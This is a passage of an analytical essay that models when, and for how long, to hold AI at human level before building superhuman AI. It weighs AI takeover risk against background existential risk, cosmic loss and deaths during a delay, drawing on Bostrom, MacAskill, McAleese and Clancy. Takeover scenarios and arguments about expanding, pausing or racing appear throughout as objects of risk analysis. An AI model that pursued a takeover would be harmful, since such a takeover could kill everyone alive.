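With a 20% risk of takeover, $u$ has to be below −4 if $f$ is 1, but only below −0.4 if $f$ is 0.1.

The more weight suffering is given, the less of it is needed to make a future worse than nothing. After allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If every life is either happy or miserable to the same degree, a weight of 4 makes a future worse than nothing when more than 20% of its lives are miserable, and a weight of 10 does so when more than about 9% are. MacAskill expects suffering to be rarer than missed opportunities for happiness, and suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing terrible ones, though he is far from certain.

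For some suffering-focused writers, $f$ may be negative. *No Easy Eutopia* notes that on certain such views, settling other star systems might be a catastrophe no matter how people divided them, and the best outcome might be to leave most of the universe as a permanent nature reserve. Someone with such a view has no reason to want expansion sooner and may not want to make it more certain. They would still want to prevent a takeover if they expected the AI to cause more suffering than humans would. If they expected it to fill space with machines that feel nothing, they would have to consider that the better long-run result. This is not a reason to welcome a takeover, which could kill everyone alive, and most philosophers who think human extinction would be an improvement reject killing people to bring it about.

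The table shows the direction of each effect when the risk of takeover is 20%. A delay of a few years has a tiny effect in every row.

| Human-guided future, f | Takeover future, u | Lowering the risk of takeover | Postponing expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | good | bad |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | bad | bad |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | good | bad |
| 0.1 | −1 | good | good |
| −0.1 | −1 | good | good |
| −0.1 | 0 | bad | good |

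Both effects favour speed only in the second row. In the last row, a delay that made a takeover less likely would be harmful overall, because the loss from the lower risk would far outweigh the gain from postponement.

### Whether delay would improve the future

A delay could change $f$ as well as $p$. If $u$ is zero, lowering the risk of takeover from 20% to 19% does no good if the delay also makes surviving futures 1.2% worse. If the delay makes them 1.2% better, its benefit roughly doubles. A 1.2% change is far too small for anyone to predict.

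One way to keep humanity's options open, according to MacAskill, is to slow down the intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in AI abilities that might follow once AI can improve itself. He expects advanced AI to rush civilisation through several potentially irreversible decisions within years or decades. Leaders might stop ageing and stay in power indefinitely. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation. Whoever reached other star systems first might keep them for good, because an attacker would have to cross light years of space in full view of the defender. More time beforehand would let people debate these decisions and agree on some rules. It would also keep existing checks on power, such as dictators dying of old age, in place for longer.

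The time might go to worse uses, though. *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in the same series, warns that many of the actions it proposes could make an international arms race worse if carried out badly. A cap would also need someone to enforce it. MacAskill describes how a government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more, until nobody could remove it. An authority with the power to stop AI development everywhere would be well placed to do this, and it might never lift the cap. A long delay could also change which country or company is ahead when development resumes, for better or worse.

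The worlds a delay saves may also be worse than average. MacAskill notes that a world that nearly suffers a catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly governed, so its future is probably worth less than the future of a world that was never in danger. If rescued worlds are worth half as much as other surviving worlds and u is zero, preventing a takeover is worth half as much as the simple formula implies.

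Whether a delay would raise or lower $f$ probably depends more on who controls the delay than on how long it lasts. If several governments agreed on a cap and could each check it, any one of them would have less room to entrench itself than if a single government imposed the cap on everyone else.

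## How long it would pay to hold AI at human level

On the impersonal argument, people should hold AI at human level only until another year of waiting would do more harm than good. That point comes eventually, because each year of safety work removes less risk than the year before, while the danger of some other catastrophe continues. So although ten years of delay lose only about two billionths of the reachable universe, the argument doesn't imply that people should wait thousands of years.

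### When to stop waiting

Suppose that safety work lowers the risk of the transition at a steady rate r, from a starting value $p_0$ to $p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years. Civilisation also has to survive the wait, and expansion starts later. If a good future that starts now is worth 1 and a takeover leaves nothing of value, a wait of $t$ years is worth

$$V(t) = e^{-(h+\delta)t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right).$$

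The exponential outside the brackets is the share of the future left after losses from background risk and astronomical waste. The expression in brackets is the chance that the transition goes well.

One more year of work lowers p by about $rp$, which raises the chance of success, $1-p$, by a fraction $rp/(1-p)$. The same year costs a fraction $h+\delta$. Waiting therefore pays as long as

$$\frac{rp}{1-p} > h+\delta.$$

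The two sides become equal, and $V$ reaches its maximum, when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{h+\delta}{r+h+\delta}, \qquad \text{which takes} \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{p^*} \text{ years}.$$

If the risk is already below $p^*$, the best wait is zero.

The table shows the result for a starting risk of 20%, safety progress of 5% a year and a δ of $2\times10^{-10}$. These inputs are illustrative, as are all those in the worked examples below, and nobody has measured r.

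| Background risk per year, h | Risk at which to stop | Best wait | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0000004% | 355 years | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 92 years | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 46 years | 93.6% |
| 1% | 17% | 4 years | 80.3% |

Building at once gives an 80% chance in every row. With a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 20 years raises this to 90.8%, which is about four-fifths of the possible gain. Waiting a full century gives 90.4%, so an error of a few decades in either direction lowers the chance only slightly. But waiting more than about 220 years is worse than not waiting, and a permanent cap is the worst choice, because a future without superhuman AI has no value in the model.

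Bostrom describes an earlier model of this kind, published by Binder in 2021. It weighs the background risk that builds up during a wait against the one-off risk of the transition. The best time to stop waiting is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk, which is the rule above without δ. If safety progress is 10% a year and background risk is 0.1%, the wait should end when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%.

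A government that thinks mainly of its own survival will stop holding AI at human level sooner. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, then under the same rule it should accept a transition risk of about 9%, although 1% would be right for humanity as a whole. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race to build AI as a contest to move first, to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment even as they acknowledge that it could end in global catastrophe.

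### What determines the length of the wait

Cosmic loss has little effect on how long it would be worth holding AI at human level. With a background risk of 0.01%, the highest estimate of δ, $7.5\times10^{-9}$, would shorten the 92-year wait by about half a day. Even with no background risk, it would only shorten the wait from 355 years to 282.

Background risk and safety progress matter far more. This table keeps the starting risk at 20% and gives the best wait in years.

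| Background risk, h | r = 1% a year | r = 5% a year | r = 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,612 | 355 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 301 | 92 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 46 | 18 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| 1% | 0 | 4 | 7 |

When background risk is low, slow safety progress calls for the longest wait, since the work takes longer and little is lost meanwhile. When background risk is high, slow progress isn't worth waiting for. (Bostrom finds a similar pattern when he considers only the life expectancy of people alive today.)

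People disagree most visibly about the starting risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk level at which to stop waiting. With r at 5% and h at 0.1%, the best wait is 33 years if the risk starts at 10%, 65 years if it starts at 50%, and 79 years if it starts at 99.99%. It is zero if the risk starts below 2%. But someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain probably also expects safety progress to be slow. If r were only 0.1% a year, the best wait from a starting risk of 99.99% would be almost 700 years.

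A higher takeover value u shortens the best wait, because it raises the stopping point to $p^*/(1-u)$. With a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait falls from 46 years to 33 when u is 0.5, and to about five months when u is 0.9. If Barnett is right that u is near 1, a cap may not be worth having.

### How large the background risk is

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022) compares the risk from AI with Ord's estimates for other dangers. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and much lower for natural disasters. Together these come to about 0.003% a year. His estimates for future technologies are far higher, at 1 in 30 per century for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Those add up to about 8% a century,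 which brings the total to roughly 0.09% a year.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a second set of figures. Half of its 170 participants were experts on particular risks, and half were "superforecasters" with a good record of predicting events over short periods. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These figures include extinction caused by AI, so they are too high to use as h. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* averages the tournament's answers using geometric means, which give less weight to extreme answers. The averages are 0.0136% a year for all causes and 0.0055% for AI. Subtracting the second from the first leaves about 0.008% for everything else, but this is only a rough method.

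In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy uses the same tournament to estimate the yearly chance that engineered pandemics cause extinction once they become easy to make. He gets 0.00016% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.023% from the experts', about 140 times as much. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post, gives one person's weakly held guesses at the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. The non-AI causes add up to just under 5%, or about 0.07% a year, mostly from unknown risks.

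| Estimate | Implied h per year | Best wait if $p_0$ = 20% and r = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Clancy, engineered pandemics, superforecasters | 0.00016% | 175 years |
| McAleese, without new technologies | 0.003% | 116 years |
| *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, all causes except AI | 0.008% | 97 years |
| Clancy, engineered pandemics, experts | 0.023% | 76 years |
| *Is it so much to ask*, all causes except AI | 0.07% | 53 years |
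| McAleese, with new technologies | 0.09% | 49 years |

The estimates of h differ by a factor of more than 500, but the longest wait is less than four times the shortest, because the length of the wait depends on the logarithm of h. Every estimate would justify waiting decades if safety progress continued at 5% a year for that long.

Clancy gives three reasons to trust the superforecasters more. Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with asteroids, so the difference suggests that some people are more pessimistic in general. Finally, biosecurity experts and futurists forecast attacks with biological weapons for 2013 to 2022, and their central estimates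 added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one happened. A single attack is very little evidence, and neither group has a record of forecasting extinction.

All these figures may be too low for a world with a cap. They cover dangers other than AI, but a cap would leave human-level AI in use, possibly for decades. Clancy argues that a shortage of specialist skills has been the main barrier to biological weapons, and that AI could reduce that shortage. Bostrom also points to swarms of autonomous drones, unstable politics and a greater danger of major war. Human-level AI could also help to detect outbreaks and design vaccines, so its overall effect on h is uncertain. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the background risk under a cap would be as low as the estimates for a world without advanced AI.

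Smaller disasters matter indirectly. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave a 23% chance that war kills more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic does. Humanity would almost certainly survive either, so they add little to h. But a major war could end an international agreement on AI or interrupt the research the cap was meant to allow.

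### Dangers that arrive on a particular date

A constant h suits dangers that are present every year, such as nuclear war, which writers on existential risk call state risks. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from crossing a threshold, such as building the first superhuman AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) analyses the two kinds separately, and the case for slowing down depends on the difference. If the yearly danger depended only on how advanced technology was, slowing all progress would increase total risk, because people would spend longer at every dangerous level on the way to a safe one. A cap can lower total risk only if the transition becomes safer with time.

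Other technologies may also bring step risks. McAleese points out that aligned superhuman AI could help people through those steps, but only if it comes first. Suppose that a new technology will arrive in 15 years and bring a one-off 8% risk of existential catastrophe, which aligned superhuman AI would prevent. Take r as 5%, h as 0.01% and the starting risk of AI as 20%. Building just before the technology arrives gives a 90.4% chance of a good future. Waiting the full 92 years gives 91.0%, so 77 more years of safety work barely make up for the extra danger. If the new technology's risk is only 1 in 30, waiting gives 95.6% and is clearly better.

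McAleese suggests also slowing the other dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. If this halved a background risk of 0.09%, the best wait would rise from 49 years to 62. But it would need more coordination than capping AI alone.

In Clancy's model of pausing science, stopping all science for a year makes people slightly poorer and less healthy later on. The pause can still be worthwhile because it also delays by a year the time when small groups can make extremely deadly viruses. During that year, something else might transform the world and remove the danger, and his main example is advanced AI. Pausing biology would thus give AI more time to arrive first, whereas a cap on AI would delay that possible protection while biology continued.

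Using the superforecasters' figures, Clancy finds that pausing science for a year is worthwhile if the future beyond that transformation is worth more than about 19,000 to 91,000 years of the world's present well-being. With the experts' figures, the threshold falls to 95 to 472 years. A billion-year future far exceeds both thresholds, so the total view would support the pause on either set of forecasts. Clancy does not recommend a pause. The dangerous knowledge may already be published, so stopping science now might not delay the danger. Faster science might also end the danger sooner, as the large research response to Covid-19 suggests. He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%, and he is reluctant to multiply that by a guess at the value of the far future.

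### If safety progress runs out

The long waits in the tables depend on the assumption that researchers keep cutting the remaining risk by the same proportion for decades or centuries. McAleese instead assumes linear progress. He guesses that AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point, so the problem takes around 50 years to solve. One point a year is more than ten times the total background risk of 0.09%, so on his numbers waiting the full 50 years is worthwhile.

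After the first 50 years, further delay would add risk without reducing any, because alignment research would already have removed all the risk from AI. McAleese says that if state risks were the only other danger, people could delay for a thousand years without much extra risk. At 0.003% a year, a thousand years would add about 3 percentage points of risk, which is small compared with the 50 points that alignment research would remove.

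The best wait shortens most if progress ends suddenly. If safety work at 5% a year stopped producing results after 15 years, the best wait would be 15 years, whether the background risk was zero or 0.1%. Progress that slows gradually toward a limit has less effect. If research could never get the risk below 10%, the best wait at a background risk of 0.1% would fall from 46 years to 35.

Bostrom expects researchers to make moderate progress on safety before AI at the relevant level exists, while they can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the actual system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that. A cap at human level would put researchers somewhere between these stages, because they would have human-level systems to study and use as assistants but not the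 superhuman system they were trying to make safe.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work lowers it at a continuous rate of 50% a year for one year, 5% a year for the next five, and 0.5% a year after that. The risk is then 12.1% after one year and 9.4% after six. Another year's work would then improve the chance of success by only about 0.05%. If background risk is 0.1% a year, people should stop after six years. If it is 0.01%, they should continue for another 314 years, until the risk is down to 2%. A tenfold difference in background risk matters much more here than in the earlier examples because the slow phase is worthwhile only when background risk is very low.

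Nobody could follow the rule exactly, because it requires knowing the current risk. In one of Bostrom's models, safety tests can identify terrible systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. With tests like that, a regulator couldn't know whether the risk had reached 2%, let alone 0.2%. A rule to lift the cap once the risk is low enough could then keep the cap in place long after it had stopped being useful.

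### A cap that nobody lifts

The model so far leaves out the permanence risk, q. Consider a 20-year cap during which p falls from 20% to 15%, with a background risk of 0.05% a year and a q of 1%. The chance of a good future is

$$0.9995^{20} \times (1-0.01) \times (1-0.15) \approx 0.83.$$

The cap raises the chance from 80% to about 83%, but the gain vanishes if q reaches about 5%. This example assumes slow safety progress, about 1.4% a year. If safety progressed 5% a year, the risk would fall to 7.4% over the same 20 years, and q would have to reach about 13% to cancel the gain.

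Bostrom describes two ways in which a series of reasonable-looking postponements could go on forever. First, people often give far too much weight to immediate downsides, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off the cold water, and a government could do the same each time a cap was due to end. Second, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, after which others like them would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if several independent actors could build the AI. The danger is greater when one dominant power or international body decides.

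If q is a one-off risk from setting up the cap, it affects whether to have one but not how long to keep it. If each extra year makes the cap harder to lift, the yearly increase in q works like background risk. With safety progress of 5% a year and h at 0.05%, the best wait is 60 years. An additional 0.05% chance each year that the cap becomes permanent cuts it to 46 years.

A q of 5% would cancel the gain only if a permanent cap also lost nearly all the value of the future. Human-level AI might still cure many diseases, build spacecraft and help people settle other stars, though probably more slowly. If a permanently capped civilisation could achieve half the value of a good future with superhuman AI, q would have to reach 12% to cancel the gain in the 20-year example. If it could achieve more than about 81%, even a cap that was certain to be permanent would be better than building superhuman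 AI now. *The AI dilemma*, a 2024 forum post by Houlden, makes a related point about an economic model in which AI raises both growth and existential risk. In that model, allowing for growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk to get it.

A civilisation that kept AI at human level permanently would have to survive for a very long time, though. At a constant background risk of 0.05% a year, it could expect to last only about 2,000 years, so its future would be worth almost nothing compared with one lasting a billion years. The value of a permanent cap therefore depends mostly on whether people could make themselves safe without superhuman AI.

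### How a cap could raise the risk

A cap might also make the transition itself more dangerous. In the 20-year example with a q of 1%, the cap is worthwhile only if p ends below about 18.4%. Safety work lowers p to 15%, so side effects that raised it by about 3.4 percentage points would cancel the benefit. Bostrom (2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and several could plausibly do that much harm.

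One risk of capping AI at human level is that chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, so developers could make a sudden leap when the cap ends. People would then have less time to notice problems than if AI had advanced steadily. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more organisations build superhuman AI, including small ones with no safety staff, and in the worst case a single personal computer would be enough.

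One reply is that a cap could cover hardware as well. McAleese suggests slowing chip improvement, or having companies that rent out computing power refuse it to customers who show no commitment to safety. He admits that slowing chip improvement would be difficult because chip makers have strong reasons to continue it. Governments could also raise a cap in stages instead of lifting it all at once. Bostrom's worry that people would miss the chance to adapt to weaker AI applies less to a cap at human level than to a complete halt, because human-level systems would remain in use.

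Development could also move to secret projects, less careful companies or less cooperative countries. Suppose a developer outside the 20-year cap might build superhuman AI after ten years, with a 40% risk of losing the future. The cap is then worse than no cap if the chance of a developer doing this exceeds about 14%. Inspections could reduce that chance, and secret projects might have fewer chips and good researchers, which would slow them down. But the incentive to cheat would grow as other developers waited, since a developer who broke the agreement would have fewer rivals close behind.

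A cap that exempts national security risks militarising AI. Work would move from companies to armed forces, which would put more emphasis on destructive uses, be less open and possibly do less competent safety research. An international ban that also covered military projects could avoid this, but only if countries agreed to inspections of some of their most secret facilities.

Other items on Bostrom's list would slow safety progress or raise background risk. Companies might spend time on paperwork that does nothing for safety, or respond to a campaign for a pause by sidelining the researchers who worry about AI. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. Countries might clash over accusations of cheating, and a recession could make them more hostile to one another. Bostrom also says that a campaign for a pause could do good even if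 it failed, for example by increasing funding for safety work. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are, so his list shows only that the side effects could outweigh the benefit of a cap.

The seriousness of these problems depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead on extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause would also be short, since he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and permanence. A strictly enforced global ban would leave the fewest places for development to move to, which would also make it the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom also considers a limited agreement in which the United States and China would suspend large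 training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

A short pause could do as much good as a long one if well timed. If researchers could lower the risk at a rate of 50% a year right after getting access to the system they needed to study, six months of work would cut a 20% risk to 15.6%. With the same background risk as in the 20-year example and almost no time for the pause to become permanent, the chance of a good future would be about 84%, slightly higher than with the 20-year cap. This result depends on a burst of progress that Bostrom considers plausible but nobody has yet seen.

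## The same question for people alive today

In the last part of his 2003 paper, Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will come to exist, and sees no loss in lives that never begin. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy a settled universe, extinction would deprive each person of the rest of a normal life, about 40 years. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

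Bostrom then argues that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, if technology stops ageing in time, and that nobody should put the chance below about 1%. Their possible gain is enormous, but they will get it only if humanity avoids catastrophe and they themselves survive. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the near certainty of dying of old age. The 2003 paper does not settle how these risks compare, and Bostrom returned to the question with numbers in 2026.

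### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between building superhuman AI at once and never building it. People live to about 73 on average and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. If aligned AI cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that building the AI kills everyone with probability $x$. Building it raises life expectancy when

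$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so when} \qquad x < 97\%.$$

He calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because AI might also prevent accidents and infections. The threshold is much lower if AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, unless it also makes those lives much better.

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
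| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom compares building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas people still die if the AI is never built.

### When to stop waiting

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate $m_0$ before the launch and at a lower rate $m_1$ after a successful one. With his figures, $m_0$ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and $m_1$ is 1/1400. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and falls at the rate r. If the launch comes after $t$ years, a person alive today can expect to live for

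$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

more years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the years that follow.

Suppose people have already waited a while and the risk now stands at $p$. Another year of waiting gives each of them a year of ordinary life, plus $rp/m_1$ expected years because the launch becomes safer. It also costs them $m_0(1-p)/m_1$ expected years, because they may die before the launch. The gains and the cost are equal when

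$$1+\frac{rp}{m_1}=\frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

Setting $p_0e^{-rt}$ equal to $p^*$ and solving for $t$ gives Bostrom's formula for the best wait:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

With safety progress of 5% a year, $p^*$ is 32%. A starting risk of 20% is already below that, so the formula gives an immediate launch, while one of 50% gives a wait of about nine years. The table compares these results with those of the impersonal model from the previous section, with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

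| Starting risk | Best wait for people alive today | Risk at that launch | Best wait on the impersonal view | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 10% | 33 years | 2% |
| 20% | none | 20% | 46 years | 2% |
| 50% | 9 years | 32% | 65 years | 2% |
| 80% | 18 years | 32% | 74 years | 2% |
| 95% | 22 years | 32% | 78 years | 2% |

The two rules have almost the same form. The main difference is that one uses the yearly risk that a person dies (2.5%), while the other uses the yearly risk that civilisation ends (0.1%).

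When the starting risk is 50%, each side would lose a lot by following the other's rule. Waiting 65 years instead of nine raises the chance of a good future from 67% to 92%, but cuts the life expectancy of people alive today from about 770 years to about 300, because in this model only a fifth of them survive until the launch.

This difference also affects what safety research achieves. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept. Selfish actors should accept even more, so he worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A developer willing to accept a 30% risk might launch as soon as a new technique cut the risk from 50% to 30%, instead of waiting.

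Under the rule, the remaining wait gets a year shorter with each year that passes, because safety work lowers the risk while the level of risk at which people should launch stays the same. One reader of the paper's forum version thought that the rule could postpone the launch forever, since people alive next year will also have 40 years left on average. But a new calculation next year would start from a lower risk, so it would not recommend the same wait again.

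### Deaths during a delay

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. That is equal to 7.6% of the 8.2 billion people now alive, although some of the dead would be children born during the delay. We would also lose about two parts in a billion of the reachable universe over the same ten years. As a share of what matters on each view, the loss to people alive today is about 40 million times as large.

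An earlier launch would not save all 620 million. It might fail, some people would still die in accidents, and new treatments would take time to reach everyone. Bostrom similarly doubts that AI just below the superhuman level would lower death rates quickly, because medicines need long trials and then years to reach most of the world.

The formula also overstates the harm of waiting because it uses too high a death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths, but the actual figure is 62 million, or 0.76%, because most people are still far from old age. Putting 0.76% into the formula lowers $p^*$ from 32% to 12%, and a starting risk of 20% then justifies waiting about ten years. The justified wait is probably somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

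Simply counting deaths gives a similar result. With a 20% risk, launching now would kill 1.64 billion people in expectation. If people wait ten years and safety progresses at 5% a year, the risk falls to 12.1%. About 620 million people die during the wait, and the launch then kills about 920 million in expectation, for a total of 1.54 billion. Waiting therefore leads to slightly fewer expected deaths, even if an early success would have saved everyone who died during the delay.

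So Bostrom's simplest model doesn't show that people alive today should want an immediate launch at a 20% risk. His more general point is better supported, because even with the lower death rate they should accept a risk of about 12%, six times the level at which waiting should stop under the impersonal model.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting gains too little to be worthwhile, while very fast progress soon lowers the risk enough that there is little reason to wait longer. With a starting risk of 95%, Bostrom's basic model gives no wait if the risk never falls, 17 years if it falls by 0.1% a year, 31 years at 1%, 15.5 years at 10% and two years at 90%. His table lists 14.3 years for the 1% case, but that doesn't fit his formula.

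He then adds three refinements, one at a time. The table shows the best wait in three of his cases.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 80%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after success is also twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
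| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the basic model, although it greatly shortened the delays worth accepting on the impersonal view. The impersonal calculation gave no value to the years spent waiting, so discounting only made a later future worth less. In the basic model, a year before the launch is worth as much as a year after it. Launching puts the next few decades at risk for the sake of later centuries, and discounting reduces the value of those centuries.

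Discounting the future shortens the wait if life after a successful launch is much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With safety progress of 5% a year and a starting risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from about nine years to 15 if life stays as good as it is now. If life becomes ten times as good, the same rate shortens the wait from about eight years to less than three months.

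At those rates, some waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 52%, however wonderful life would be afterwards, because even people who care only about reaching that life want the best chance of reaching it.

Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom represents this by making the value of a life grow more slowly than its length. In his middle case, based on studies in health economics, value is proportional to length to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 67% more valuable, so a person would need a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet. Risk aversion lengthens most waits, but if the choice is between building AI at once and never building it, the threshold falls only from 97% to about 93%.

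Progress in ordinary medicine could make a much larger difference. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that treatments would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, since most people could still expect to be alive. In the formula, a 90% fall in the death rate lowers $p^*$ from 32% to about 3%. A starting risk of 20% would then justify waiting about 35 years. A cap that still allowed human-level AI to work on ageing would therefore be much better for people alive today than one that also stopped medical research.

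Several forum readers complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Some also raised cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but said that longevity research has been slow so far and that almost nobody signs up for cryonics, even though existing methods may already preserve people well enough. Because he doesn't estimate how soon ageing treatments will arrive, his shorter waits apply to a world in which only superhuman AI can extend life by much.

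### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's more elaborate models include the burst of safety progress he expects once researchers have the actual system. The risk falls 70% a year during the burst, 25% a year for a while afterward, and eventually only 2% a year.

If the risk falls by 70% a year, half a year would cut it from 20% to about 11%. At 5% a year, the same improvement would take nearly 12 years. A short pause after the system exists is therefore worth much more to people alive today than an equal delay beforehand. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts months or a few years.

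When he also lets people choose how quickly to reach that stage, in many scenarios it is best to get there faster than they otherwise would, and in some it is best to speed up first and pause afterwards. People lose only a little safety by hurrying through the years of slow progress, and fewer of them die before the burst begins.

Another model accounts for uncertainty about how dangerous the first such system will be. Its starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability of failing a test equals the current risk. The average risk before any test is 50%. Ignoring the improvement between tests, one pass would lower the estimate to about 20% and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best policy is to launch early after passes and keep working after failures.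 Unless the system starts out very dangerous, this usually means launching within a year or two. Bostrom points out that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

He sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": move quickly towards the ability to build superhuman AI, then be ready to slow down before scaling it up and releasing it widely. This puts the pause later than a cap at human level would. On the impersonal view, the burst is also a reason to save some of the waiting for the end, but there is much less reason to hurry beforehand, because individual deaths make up so little of what is at stake.

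Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy recommendation. Nobody controls the date of superhuman AI, and a badly designed pause could backfire. He also leaves the impersonal analysis for later, and in the forum version he warns that it might never get done.

### Old and young, rich and poor

The averages don't show how sharply people's interests conflict. Under the formula, with safety progress of 5% a year, someone who can expect ten more years of life should favour an immediate launch at any risk below 66%. For someone who can expect 60 more years, the threshold is 24%. Healthy people in their early twenties have even less reason to hurry, because their yearly risk of death is already as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch. Launching this year instead of next would add almost nothing to their lifespan, while any safety progress in between would make the launch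 less likely to kill them.

Poverty and illness also make an early launch more attractive, because people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. Many theories of social welfare give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier date than a plain average would, particularly since the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He finds that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, despite being younger, because life expectancy at birth in the poorest countries can be more than 25 years below that in the richest.

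The best launch date depends on what makes someone badly off. If people are worse off when they have fewer years left, the old get extra weight and the best date moves earlier. If people are worse off when they have lived fewer years so far, the young get extra weight and the date moves later. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He doesn't think the child has a stronger claim to it just because the adult has already lived longer.

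He takes more seriously the idea that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little. If so, the best launch date would be much later, since the old would gain little from a launch and the young would risk missing their 70 years. But he thinks the idea is appealing because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. Even now, old people value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

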